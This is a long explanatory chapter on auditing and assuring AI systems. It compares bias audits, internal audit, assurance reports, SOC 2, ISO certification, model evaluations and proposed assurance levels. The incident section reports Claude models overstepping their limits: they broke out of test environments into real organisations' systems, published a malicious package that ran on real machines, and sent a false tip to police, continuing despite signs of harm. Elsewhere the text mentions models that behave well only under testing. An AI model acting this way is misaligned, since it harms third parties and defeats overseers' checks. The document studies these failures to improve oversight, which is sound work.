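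*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in employers' published audits were above 0.8. US regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb and treat anything lower as a sign of possible discrimination. The high ratios could mean that the tools are fair, or that employers with poor ratios did not publish them. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may be part of the explanation.

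For their own study, Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Most of the audits again showed no ratios below 0.8, but many applicants hadn't stated their sex or race. When the researchers allowed for those applicants, they found that the tools' ratios could often fall below 0.8.

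Suppose 100 of 400 men (25%) and 84 of 400 women (21%) pass a screening, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.84. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex, and 30 of them passed. If they were 100 men, of whom 25 passed, and 100 women, of whom 5 passed, the true pass rates are 25% for men and 17.8% for women, and the ratio is 0.71.

Pooling data across positions can also hide a problem. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing ratios for a single position from ratios for all positions combined. Suppose a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for a warehouse job, and 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for an office job. The ratio is 0.5 for women in the warehouse job and 0.5 for men in the office job, but when the auditor merges the data, 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women pass, and the ratio is 1.0.

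Readers can't always compare one year's audit with the next. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often erased the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The city keeps no public collection of the audits.

The city's consumer and worker protection department was supposed to catch violations, mainly by responding to complaints. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study. For its December 2025 audit, which covered July 2023 to June 2025, the state comptroller's office made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline. According to DLA Piper, 75% of those calls never reached the department. A lack of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

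The comptroller's auditors also rechecked the published bias audits of 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. The department had found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential ones. These figures don't give an exact error rate, because the 17 are only potential violations and one company may account for several. But even if only half of them were confirmed, the department would have missed most of the problems in documents it had already read.

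The department was independent of the employers, but its review was still inaccurate. DLA Piper's account of the audit attributes this to procedure, as staff hadn't used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These could help show how much weight an employer actually gives the tool's score, which can't be determined from a website.

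### Anthropic's searches for incidents

Anthropic missed an incident even though it had more access to its own records than any outsider. On 21 July 2026 its competitor OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later and found three incidents within a day. It reported them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

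In all three cases, Claude was doing a hacking exercise in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The two that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the break-ins.

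The search covered the 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. To compile the runs quickly, the company used an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts (the records of what a model wrote and did). Staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator that was due to review the incidents. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's inventory was incomplete, as was the lender's, which omitted ten systems.

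Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is much better evidence than the July search, and the four known incidents served as a check on the method, though a small one. A search that catches only 70% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The staff also knew what those four looked like, so an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to find.

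Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it in effect accepted Claude's self-report, describing the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because Claude's written reasoning kept calling the internet a simulation. For the September report, researchers replayed parts of the most serious incident and edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards finishing the task, and wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

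Anthropic's claim to have found no other incidents "of similar or worse severity" also did not rule out milder ones. On 9 October, Anthropic reported some in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), including cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. It described the impact of the cases found so far as minimal and named none of the organisations, partly at their request.

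The Philadelphia police issued their own statement about one incident. On 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a police website for unsolved murders and indicated that it might have information about a real case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police had not known about it before then.

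The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The impact was small, but only because the recipient treated the tip as spam. A company that rates incidents by outcome could give the same low rating to a tip that a control stopped and a tip that was lost by chance. The lender's 300 default letters raise the same problem.

### What self-reports do well

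If Anthropic had not reported its four incidents itself, outsiders would probably have learned about them much later, if at all. The company was able to publish three of them within a week of starting its search because it already had the transcripts and staff who understood them. An outside auditor would first have had to negotiate for access. The organisations whose systems Claude entered had not noticed the incidents, so they could not have reported them.

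Self-reports can also contain detail that outsiders would struggle to reconstruct. In July Anthropic described step by step how Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model needed an account on a public software registry, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It failed to get money for a number, found an email provider that didn't require one, and uploaded the package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic later released the transcript, so outsiders could check the company's interpretation against it.

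Anthropic said its search was incomplete and its account of Claude's beliefs overconfident partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Its descriptions of the three incidents have held up better than its incident count or its account of Claude's beliefs. A reader of any early self-report might reasonably trust the descriptions of events more than the count or the explanations, and expect the count to rise.

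Insiders also know where their own controls are weak. In its August post, Anthropic wrote that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Like an owner's report that a system isn't green, such an admission deserves more weight than a reassurance. It also helps an auditor decide which records to request first.

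## What can internal audit verify, and where does it stop?

The lender's compliance office wrote the quarterly report, so the board needs someone else to check it. Inside the company, that is the job of the internal auditors, the third line, who answer to the board.

A compliance office mostly responds to what the business is doing, by advising on new products, chasing late returns and compiling the next report. Internal auditors choose what to examine. Their head proposes a plan, typically for the next 12 months, and the board approves it, so the head of lending can't keep the credit-scoring model off it. Compliance officers also tend to work with whatever a team sends them, whereas internal auditing standards entitle auditors to any records, systems and staff they need, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

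Internal auditors also follow up on the problems they report. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) list monitoring action plans among the profession's 15 principles. At the lender, the deadline for fixing one system's rejection letters has already moved twice. If internal auditors had found that fault, they would report each missed date to the board and decide for themselves when the fix was complete.

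### One audit, from plan to closure

Suppose the internal auditors examine the control that should have caught the May incident, in which the chatbot told 14 customers they could skip a payment. Under this control, a filter flags doubtful conversations, and customer-service staff review them and investigate any wrong advice.

To plan an audit, Gomez and colleagues start from a risk, trace the steps by which it could lead to harm, and mark the controls along the way. Each control is a candidate for an audit. For the chatbot, a wrong answer leads to a missed payment, and the missed payment damages the customer's credit record. The controls are the tests before release, the review of flagged conversations and the corrections that staff send to customers. The review failed in May, so the head of internal audit puts it first, and the board approves 30 working days for it in October. (In the illustrative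 plan that Gomez and colleagues drew up for a frontier developer, each audit takes 80 to 100 days.)

The auditors take their criteria from the lender's own policy. Under that policy, staff must review a flagged conversation within two working days. If the advice was wrong, staff must find every customer who received it and correct the advice.

The auditors first assess design effectiveness, which is whether the control would work if everyone followed it. This one wouldn't, because the filter looks for words of complaint, and a customer who has just heard that she can skip a payment has no reason to complain.

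Next, the auditors check operating effectiveness, or whether staff do what the procedure requires. They sample 60 of the 600 conversations flagged since April and take the review times from the system's log instead of asking the team. Staff reviewed 51 on time and 9 late.

The auditors then redo the May investigation. The chatbot began giving the wrong answer on 11 April, but staff first searched for affected customers on 31 May. Because the system deletes conversations after 30 days, the 14 customers they found were only those in the surviving records. If the error was as common from 11 to 30 April, about nine more customers received the same wrong advice (14 ÷ 30 × 20 ≈ 9), which nobody has corrected.

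Gomez and colleagues' example of an audit finding is a similar fault, in which a developer's standard retention rules deleted key data before anyone could investigate an incident. They rate it "medium" and recommend keeping flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. The lender's auditors write up their finding in the same form, with the evidence, the consequence and a recommendation. The head of customer service agrees to keep conversations for 90 days and to redesign the filter by 31 December, subject to legal advice on data protection. He also agrees to write to everyone who used the chatbot in late April.

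In January he emails to say that the work is done, but the auditors test it before closing the finding. In late March they ask for a conversation from early January, and they run the new filter on conversations in which cheerful customers got wrong advice. They close the finding only after they receive the January conversation and the filter catches the errors.

### Effective challenge in banks

That audit established how staff review conversations, but not how often the chatbot is wrong. Measuring that takes a different kind of expert. Banks give this work to validators for their statistical models. The Federal Reserve describes good practice as "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes.

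A validator of the lender's credit-scoring model would examine its design, for example whether the data suit the loans. She would compare its predictions with what borrowers later did, and watch for changes in customers or markets that make the model less reliable.

Suppose she concludes that version 7 shouldn't decide loans above £5,000. If the head of personal lending can ignore her conclusion, the lender has expertise and independence but no effective challenge.

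The Federal Reserve sees internal auditors' role as judging whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective, and whether staff follow the policies. Auditors generally don't repeat the validation themselves. They might take the last 20 validation reports and count how many led to a change, a limit or a refusal. If none did, either all the models were good or the bank ignored the validators, and the auditors would have to read the reports to find out which.

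The Federal Reserve also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. A separate reporting line makes it easier for a reviewer to object to a fault she has found, but it doesn't help her find it.

### Schuett's case for frontier developers

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wants each company that trains the most capable models to have an internal audit function. Judging by public information, none of them seemed to have one when he wrote *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023).

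He argues that a board's non-executive directors work part-time and learn about risks mainly from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and a head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment.

Internal auditors could also find safety practices that don't work. Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's evaluations might mislead. Staff may never run the test that matters, or the results may not carry over from the laboratory to real use. The people who run the tests may be the ones who want to release the model, and a model could one day learn to behave well only during tests. Internal auditors could ask how staff chose the tests and sit in on discussions of the results. They could also check whether the company keeps its promise to pause when safeguards are inadequate, because a pause is so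 expensive that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate.

Schuett also proposes a less typical use of internal audit. If an engineer believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but her manager threatens to fire her if she speaks up, she could go to the internal auditors. They could take the matter to the board without sensitive details leaving the company.

He concedes that all this slows developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and auditors who found flaws in that work might have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He thinks such a delay could benefit the developer, since Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. He also concedes that senior managers can compromise internal auditors' independence through informal influence, and that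 the benefits depend on finding people who know both AI and auditing. He thinks these problems call for precautions but don't outweigh the benefits.

The evidence for those benefits is indirect. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention in other companies, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. A better-informed board must also be able to act on what it learns. Some of OpenAI's directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information, and then had to resign. Schuett says it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed.

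According to Gomez and colleagues, audits of governance (who may approve a release, what the board sees) are the cheapest kind, and their findings stay valid longest. But a company could pass such an audit while its technical controls are failing. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reference company Equifax had risk registers and written incident policies but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

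### Twelve safety frameworks, graded

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks that explain how they manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). One researcher scored the governance criteria, another the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

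On internal audit, seven of the twelve scored zero.

| Company | Internal audit score | What the company commits to in its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | General corporate governance, including internal audit, but it is unclear whether auditors would examine AI risks or only procedure |
| G42 | 25% | Internal audits of compliance with the policy, but not of whether the controls work |
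| Anthropic | 25% | Some independent validation and internal compliance reviews, but no specific internal audit function |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | Governance reviews by an unspecified body |
| xAI | 10% | Regular reviews of its own adherence |
| Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI | 0% | No internal audit |

These scores measure published commitments, not practice. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA are listed companies, where internal audit is standard, so they very probably have internal auditors. A zero means only that the company hasn't publicly given them a role in its safety framework. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's scores.

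Several companies promised more outside review than internal audit. On a separate criterion for external audit, G42 scored 90%, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 50%. Anthropic limited its roughly annual outside review to procedural compliance, so neither internal nor external auditors were clearly assigned to judge whether its safeguards work.

The grade for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Stelling and colleagues did not score the separate Frontier Compliance Framework the company published in December 2025, or version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may push developers further. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign it must assign responsibility for assessing their risk processes and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The companies can still choose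 who does the assessing.

### When an outside auditor may use the work

If the lender later hires an external auditor to examine the chatbot, she may not need to repeat all of the internal auditors' work. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the conditions for using that work in *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013). The standard covers audits of financial statements, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

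The external auditor must first judge whether the internal auditors' position in the organisation supports their objectivity, whether they are competent, and whether they work systematically, with quality control. If they fall short on any of these, she can't use their work. A group of staff who do similar checks without meeting these conditions counts as one of the company's own controls, which she has to test like any other. The internal safety reviewers at many AI developers would probably fall into this category.

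Even when all the conditions hold, the external auditor must do more of the work herself when it involves more judgement or a higher risk of serious error. She could use the internal auditors' sample of 60 conversations to check whether staff met the two-day deadline, because that only requires reading timestamps. But she should decide for herself whether the chatbot's answers would mislead a borrower in financial difficulty.

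The IAASB also requires her to read the internal auditors' reports, assess their evidence and redo some of their work. She might recheck 10 of the 60 conversations. If she found that the internal auditors had recorded two late reviews as on time, she would have good reason to test a new sample herself. She alone is responsible for the signed opinion, however much of their work she uses.

### The limits of working inside

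Redoing a sample catches careless work, but it may not catch a mistake that everyone in the company shares. If the lender's internal auditors plan their audits from the compliance office's list of 50 systems, they won't audit anything in the car-finance subsidiary, because nobody has searched it. The Federal Reserve similarly warns that when models rely on the same data or assumptions, one error can affect several of them at once. An internal auditor at Anthropic who accepted that the test environments had no internet access would likewise have had no reason to look for break-ins.

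Internal auditors also depend on the company for their salaries, and often for their next job. Schuett therefore regards outside auditors as an important complement.

The skills shortage makes independence harder to keep. A developer can teach auditors about AI or teach AI specialists to audit, and Schuett suggests a mix of both. But a safety researcher who moves into internal audit would need a cooling-off period before auditing controls she helped design. Gomez and colleagues prefer an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The arrangement can also change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

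Outsiders rarely see the results, because internal auditors report them to management and the board. Publishing every finding would help customers, but staff would probably become less candid with the auditors.

Internal auditors can see more than external auditors, and see it sooner. They already work within the company's security systems, so the company can show them material that it wouldn't send to an outside firm. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major new models appear about every 110 days, so an auditor who visits once a year would miss about three releases between visits. Internal auditors can return after each release or carry out a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance.

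Internal auditors still need a reason to look, as Anthropic's January break-in, which went unnoticed for a long time, shows. If an internal audit plan had covered the company's test environments that spring, someone outside the testing team would have had to check whether they were really cut off from the internet.

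## What kinds of outside statement exist, and what does each one claim?

Customers and regulators rarely see what internal auditors find, so they have to rely on statements from outside bodies, such as assurance reports, certificates and test results. A company can advertise any of these as proof that someone independent has checked its AI. But many of them cover the organisation around a model, so a company could hold several even if the model itself has a serious fault.

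Suppose the lender wants to rent its credit-scoring model to a small regional bank, and the bank asks for independent evidence that the model is fair. Version 7 has a fault that nobody at the lender has noticed. The data source added in April shows how long people have held accounts in the country, which counts against applicants who grew up abroad. The model approves 300 of 500 applicants born in the country (60%) but only 42 of 100 born abroad (42%), though the two groups are equally likely to repay. The ratio of the two rates is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.7, below the 0.8 minimum in the lender's policy. Under that policy, however, staff compare approval rates only by sex and age, and version 7 passes both tests.

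### Assurance reports under ISAE 3000

The lender could hire an accounting firm to examine whether staff followed the fairness policy from July to December. The firm would probably use ISAE 3000, the IAASB's standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts.

The standard has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the firm has to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. It might repeat the fairness tests on every model update and check the test data against the original applications. It then gives a positive opinion, which for the lender could read:

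> In our opinion, the lender complied, in all material respects, with its fairness policy from 1 July to 31 December.

The words "in all material respects" allow for errors too small to change a reader's decision.

For limited assurance, the firm does less. It may rely more on questions to staff, examine fewer updates, or use quarterly figures instead of monthly ones. Its conclusion takes a negative form:

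> Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the lender did not comply, in all material respects, with its fairness policy from 1 July to 31 December.

The amount of work behind that sentence varies widely, because limited assurance can fall anywhere between just above "clearly more than inconsequential" and just below reasonable assurance. The firm must therefore summarise its procedures, usually in more detail than it would for reasonable assurance, and the bank should read that summary before relying on the conclusion. A firm that can't find enough evidence for a positive opinion is not allowed to switch to limited assurance partway through for that reason.

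At either level, the firm reaches one of four outcomes. Suppose the policy applied to ten model updates during the six months:

- Clean, or "unmodified": staff tested all ten updates, or any gaps were too small to matter.
- Qualified: the conclusion holds "except for" a matter that the firm describes. For example, staff skipped the age test on two important updates but otherwise followed the policy.
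- Adverse: the lender's claim is wrong. Staff skipped the tests on eight of the ten updates.
- Disclaimer: the firm gives no conclusion because it couldn't get enough evidence. Staff say they ran all the tests, but someone has deleted the results.

The choice often depends on whether a problem is "pervasive", meaning roughly that it affects a large part of the claim or something fundamental to understanding it. If staff had lost the results for only one update, the firm would probably give a qualified conclusion instead of a disclaimer.

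With version 7, the lender would get a clean report, and the report would be correct, because staff did run the tests that the policy requires. ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria, so a careful firm should refuse to sign a statement that "the model is fair" based only on tests by sex and age. But the lender can choose to have the firm examine only the narrower claim that "we followed our fairness policy."

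Sometimes the firm gives its opinion on the company's own statement. If the lender writes that it followed the policy except in October, the firm may be able to conclude that this statement is fair, provided it draws attention to the admission. A customer who hears only that the lender got a clean opinion wouldn't learn about the October lapse. Conclusions about processes normally cover only the period examined, so the firm gives no opinion on what staff will do afterward.

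An accounting firm would probably need an outside data scientist for this work. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on using such experts, and the changes apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### SOC 2 reports

The lender would run the model for the regional bank on its own computers, so the bank would probably ask for a SOC 2 report as well. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created this type of report for companies that provide services to other organisations. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), management describes its system and asserts that its controls work, and an auditor gives an opinion on the description and the controls. The auditor uses the AICPA's "trust services criteria", which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, though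 a report need not cover all five.

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they operated over a period. The audit firm Schellman describes Type 1 as a stepping stone that companies often use before Type 2. Suppose the lender has a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to the model. On 30 June an auditor finds that the rule exists and that the software supports it, and the lender gets a clean Type 1 report. If a second engineer then approves only 15 of 25 sampled changes over the following year, an auditor would discover this only through a Type 2 examination.

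Keiter's *What you need to know about the auditor opinion in SOC 2* includes a sample Type 2 opinion on a fictional company. The auditor concludes that the company's controls "operated effectively throughout the period" of one year, providing reasonable assurance that the company met its "service commitments and system requirements". The company makes those commitments itself, so if the lender promised the bank a secure and reliable service but promised nothing about fairness, a clean opinion has no bearing on fairness. Adding the processing integrity criteria wouldn't help much, because they concern whether a system processes data completely and accurately, and version 7 calculates exactly the score its designers intended.

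A company may also leave its suppliers' controls out of the system description, which auditors call the carve-out method. A chatbot vendor could therefore get a clean report that excludes the controls of the company that developed its language model. The accounting firm KPMG expects upcoming revisions to the criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. These revisions may bring more AI controls into the reports, but checking how engineers approve changes to a model doesn't test the model's decisions.

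Most people see only a SOC 2 badge on a website, because auditors restrict the report to readers who know enough about the system to interpret it. The bank could get the full report, and it should read the list of tests and results in a Type 2 report, because an auditor can give a clean opinion even if some tests failed. The bank should also check when the audit period ended. If that was months ago, the lender may offer a "bridge letter" saying that nothing important has changed since, but management writes that letter and the auditor doesn't check it.

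### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

A certifier checks how the lender manages its AI against the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. If satisfied, it certifies that the lender's AI management system conforms to the standard within a stated scope, such as "credit scoring and customer service". The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit in each of the first two years.

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets requirements for the certifiers themselves, supplementing the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that the standard includes specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff because this certification market is new. BSI's announcement (2025) presented the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI, the UK's national standards body, also sells these certificates, so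 it benefits if customers distrust its less established competitors. The problem is still real, because a certificate from someone who doesn't understand AI would be worth little.

Even a competent certifier could approve the lender while version 7 is in use. She would ask who owns the model, read the assessment of its effects on applicants, check the records of the fairness tests and confirm that the right person approved the release. She would find all of this in order. No record includes the approval rate for applicants born abroad, because nobody has calculated it. A good certifier would probably ask why the policy covers only sex and age. But ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a minimum ratio or list the groups to compare, so the lender could answer that it had considered the question and made a choice.

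The lender could keep its certificate even after discovering the bias. A management system is supposed to find, record and correct faults. If the compliance office measured the ratio of 0.7 in December and scheduled a fix for March, the certifier could treat this as evidence that the management system works, even though the model would reject people unfairly for another three months. Similarly, a developer might hold a certificate for a well-run process that tests whether its model helps with cyberattacks, while the model still gives such help when users ask in a way the tests don't cover.

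The certificate suggests that someone at the lender is responsible for the model and that a complaint about rejected applicants would lead to an investigation. A lender like that is more likely to find and fix the bias eventually, but the bank still doesn't know whether version 7 is fair today.

### Conformity assessment of a product

A conformity assessment can also cover the model itself. The assessor checks a particular version against specified requirements and, if the version meets them, issues a statement saying so.

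Version 7 would fail if those requirements included a minimum ratio of 0.8 for applicants born abroad. It would pass if they only required the lender to measure the model's accuracy and document its fairness tests. The bank therefore needs to read the requirements as well as the certificate, and to check which version the certificate covers.

Product certification works well for a kettle. A standard can limit how hot the handle gets, and kettles of the same design behave almost identically in every kitchen. But a scoring model's approval rates depend on who applies. If the assessor tested the model on the lender's past applicants and the regional bank serves a town with many recent arrivals, the bank could see very different results. An assessment of the product also can't establish that the bank will use it for its intended purpose.

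Providers can issue some statements of conformity without an outside assessor. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets providers of many high-risk systems assess their own products and sign a declaration. The bank should check who signed, because a provider's own declaration is self-reported.

### Model evaluations before release

Evaluators run tests on a model and report what it did. If one of them had put the 600 applications through version 7 before its release and compared approval rates by country of birth, she would have found the ratio of 0.7. A gap of 18 percentage points in a sample of this size is unlikely to be chance. She wouldn't have needed to see the lender's policies or interview anyone. But she couldn't have said whether the lender would fix the problem, or whether its other models had similar problems.

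Evaluators of frontier models often look for dangerous abilities and often report finding no evidence of them. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a three-week evaluation that concludes "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". How reassuring this is depends on how hard the evaluators looked. If a model has a 1 in 200 chance of giving a dangerous answer on each attempt, evaluators who make 100 independent attempts have a 61% chance of seeing none (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). More skilled evaluators might also find a way of asking that gets a dangerous answer every time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in developers' safety reasoning, and notes that small changes to the wording of a test can change the results.

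Evaluators may also have tested something slightly different from the product that customers get. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments as of December 2025 were one-off, and companies frequently updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back. The documents that developers publish with new models sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, so readers couldn't ask what they had done.

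Government institutes in the UK and the US have tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. A statement about a period that has ended can't prevent harm in this way, so there is good reason to evaluate a model early even if the evaluators can't examine the whole company.

### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

The certifier examined the lender's organisation and missed a fault in the model. Evaluators can make the opposite mistake if they test one well-behaved model and draw conclusions about the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error. A frontier developer has many models, including versions for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. It may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up a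 trained model) easy to steal, and a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far an audit has gone. They wrote the levels for frontier developers, not for companies like the lender that mainly use AI in their own business.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Resistance to deception |
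|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells her | Would miss deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, incident records, interviews across departments | That her samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving her | Would catch cherry-picked results but miss sophisticated fraud |
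| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Would catch most concealment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Should catch deliberate deception, even by a company with large resources |

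At AAL-1, the auditor runs her own tests on one system but mostly accepts the company's account of everything else. At AAL-2, she also repeats a sample of the company's internal tests, checks that the model she examined is the one customers get, and compares records of decisions with the company's policies. She could then confirm, for example, that the company followed its release rules for a particular launch.

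Brundage and colleagues judge that the best current practice reaches AAL-1. They count among the first examples a review by METR, an outside evaluator, of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group could be defined as companies that, during the past year, have produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

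In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 out of reach at the time, but thought AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

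An auditor could use AAL-3 access to conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level doesn't mean the company did well. The names can also mislead. AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", like the lower level in ISAE 3000, but Brundage and colleagues concede that such work wouldn't qualify as an audit under some other fields' standards. Each level also combines several features, such as access and duration, that may not occur together in practice. An auditor who gets the model's weights for two weeks has some of the access of AAL-3 but barely the time of AAL-1. A company that cites a level should therefore also publish the audit's access, duration and assumptions.

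### A smaller role for outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes outside assessment more narrowly. It regards assessors as complementing internal safety work, not replacing it. Brundage and colleagues agree with that, but the two accounts differ on how much outsiders should see and who decides what they examine.

In the Frontier Model Forum's account, developers bring in assessors where they think it appropriate and give them the minimum information necessary. The assessors may rerun the developer's tests, review its methods, or check whether the evidence supports its safety conclusions. They may also use their own methods, including attempts to get around the safeguards. The report describes Forum members' practices without setting a standard, and it does not cover broader AI auditing or regulatory compliance.

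How much this difference matters depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose a developer reports that its new model scores just below the level that would require extra safeguards against misuse in biology.

If staff made a scoring mistake, an assessor working on the Forum's terms could find it by rerunning the test. The Forum recommends reruns particularly for surprising results and those close to a threshold. An AAL-1 auditor would probably be no better at finding such a mistake.

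If staff ran the test five times and reported only the lowest score, a rerun might give a higher one. But the assessor could easily attribute the difference to chance, since a model's answers vary from run to run. An AAL-2 auditor who samples the test logs might find the other four runs.

If the developer is also using a more capable model internally and hasn't told anyone outside, the assessor and the AAL-2 auditor would probably both miss it. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect undisclosed major training runs only at AAL-3, by accounting for how the developer uses its computing power.

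The two accounts are similar in practice at AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for everyone now. They differ more at AAL-2, mainly because the auditor sees records that the developer didn't select for her. Even then, she may miss rare events. In its first search, Anthropic found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. If each break-in occurred in a separate run, an auditor who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them (1,000 × 3 / 141,006 ≈ 0.02).

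The Forum has good reasons for caution, since each outsider with access to weights or training data is another possible source of leaks, and few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Both accounts come from interested parties. The Forum's members are companies that the auditors would examine, while several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI developers. Minimum access seems adequate for checking one test result, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a company manages its risks well overall, because the company decided what the assessor would see.

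### The statements compared

The table omits AAL-3 and AAL-4, which remain proposals for the future.

| Statement | What the outsider examines | Criteria | Period | Typical conclusion | What a reader may not infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000, reasonable assurance | A specific claim, in depth | A named law, standard or policy | Stated date or period | "In our opinion, the company complied" | That the criteria were strict enough |
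| ISAE 3000, limited assurance | A specific claim, with less work | A named law, standard or policy | Stated date or period | "Nothing has come to our attention" | That more work would find nothing |
| SOC 2, Type 1 | Design of a service provider's controls | Trust services criteria | One date | The design is suitable | That staff use the controls |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Design and operation of the controls | Trust services criteria | Stated period | The controls operated effectively | That the model's decisions are fair or safe |
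| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The system for managing AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Usually three years, with yearly checks | The system conforms, within a stated scope | That any particular model is fair or safe |
| Product conformity assessment | One product or version | Requirements for that product | The version assessed | The product meets the requirements | That it works equally well for other users |
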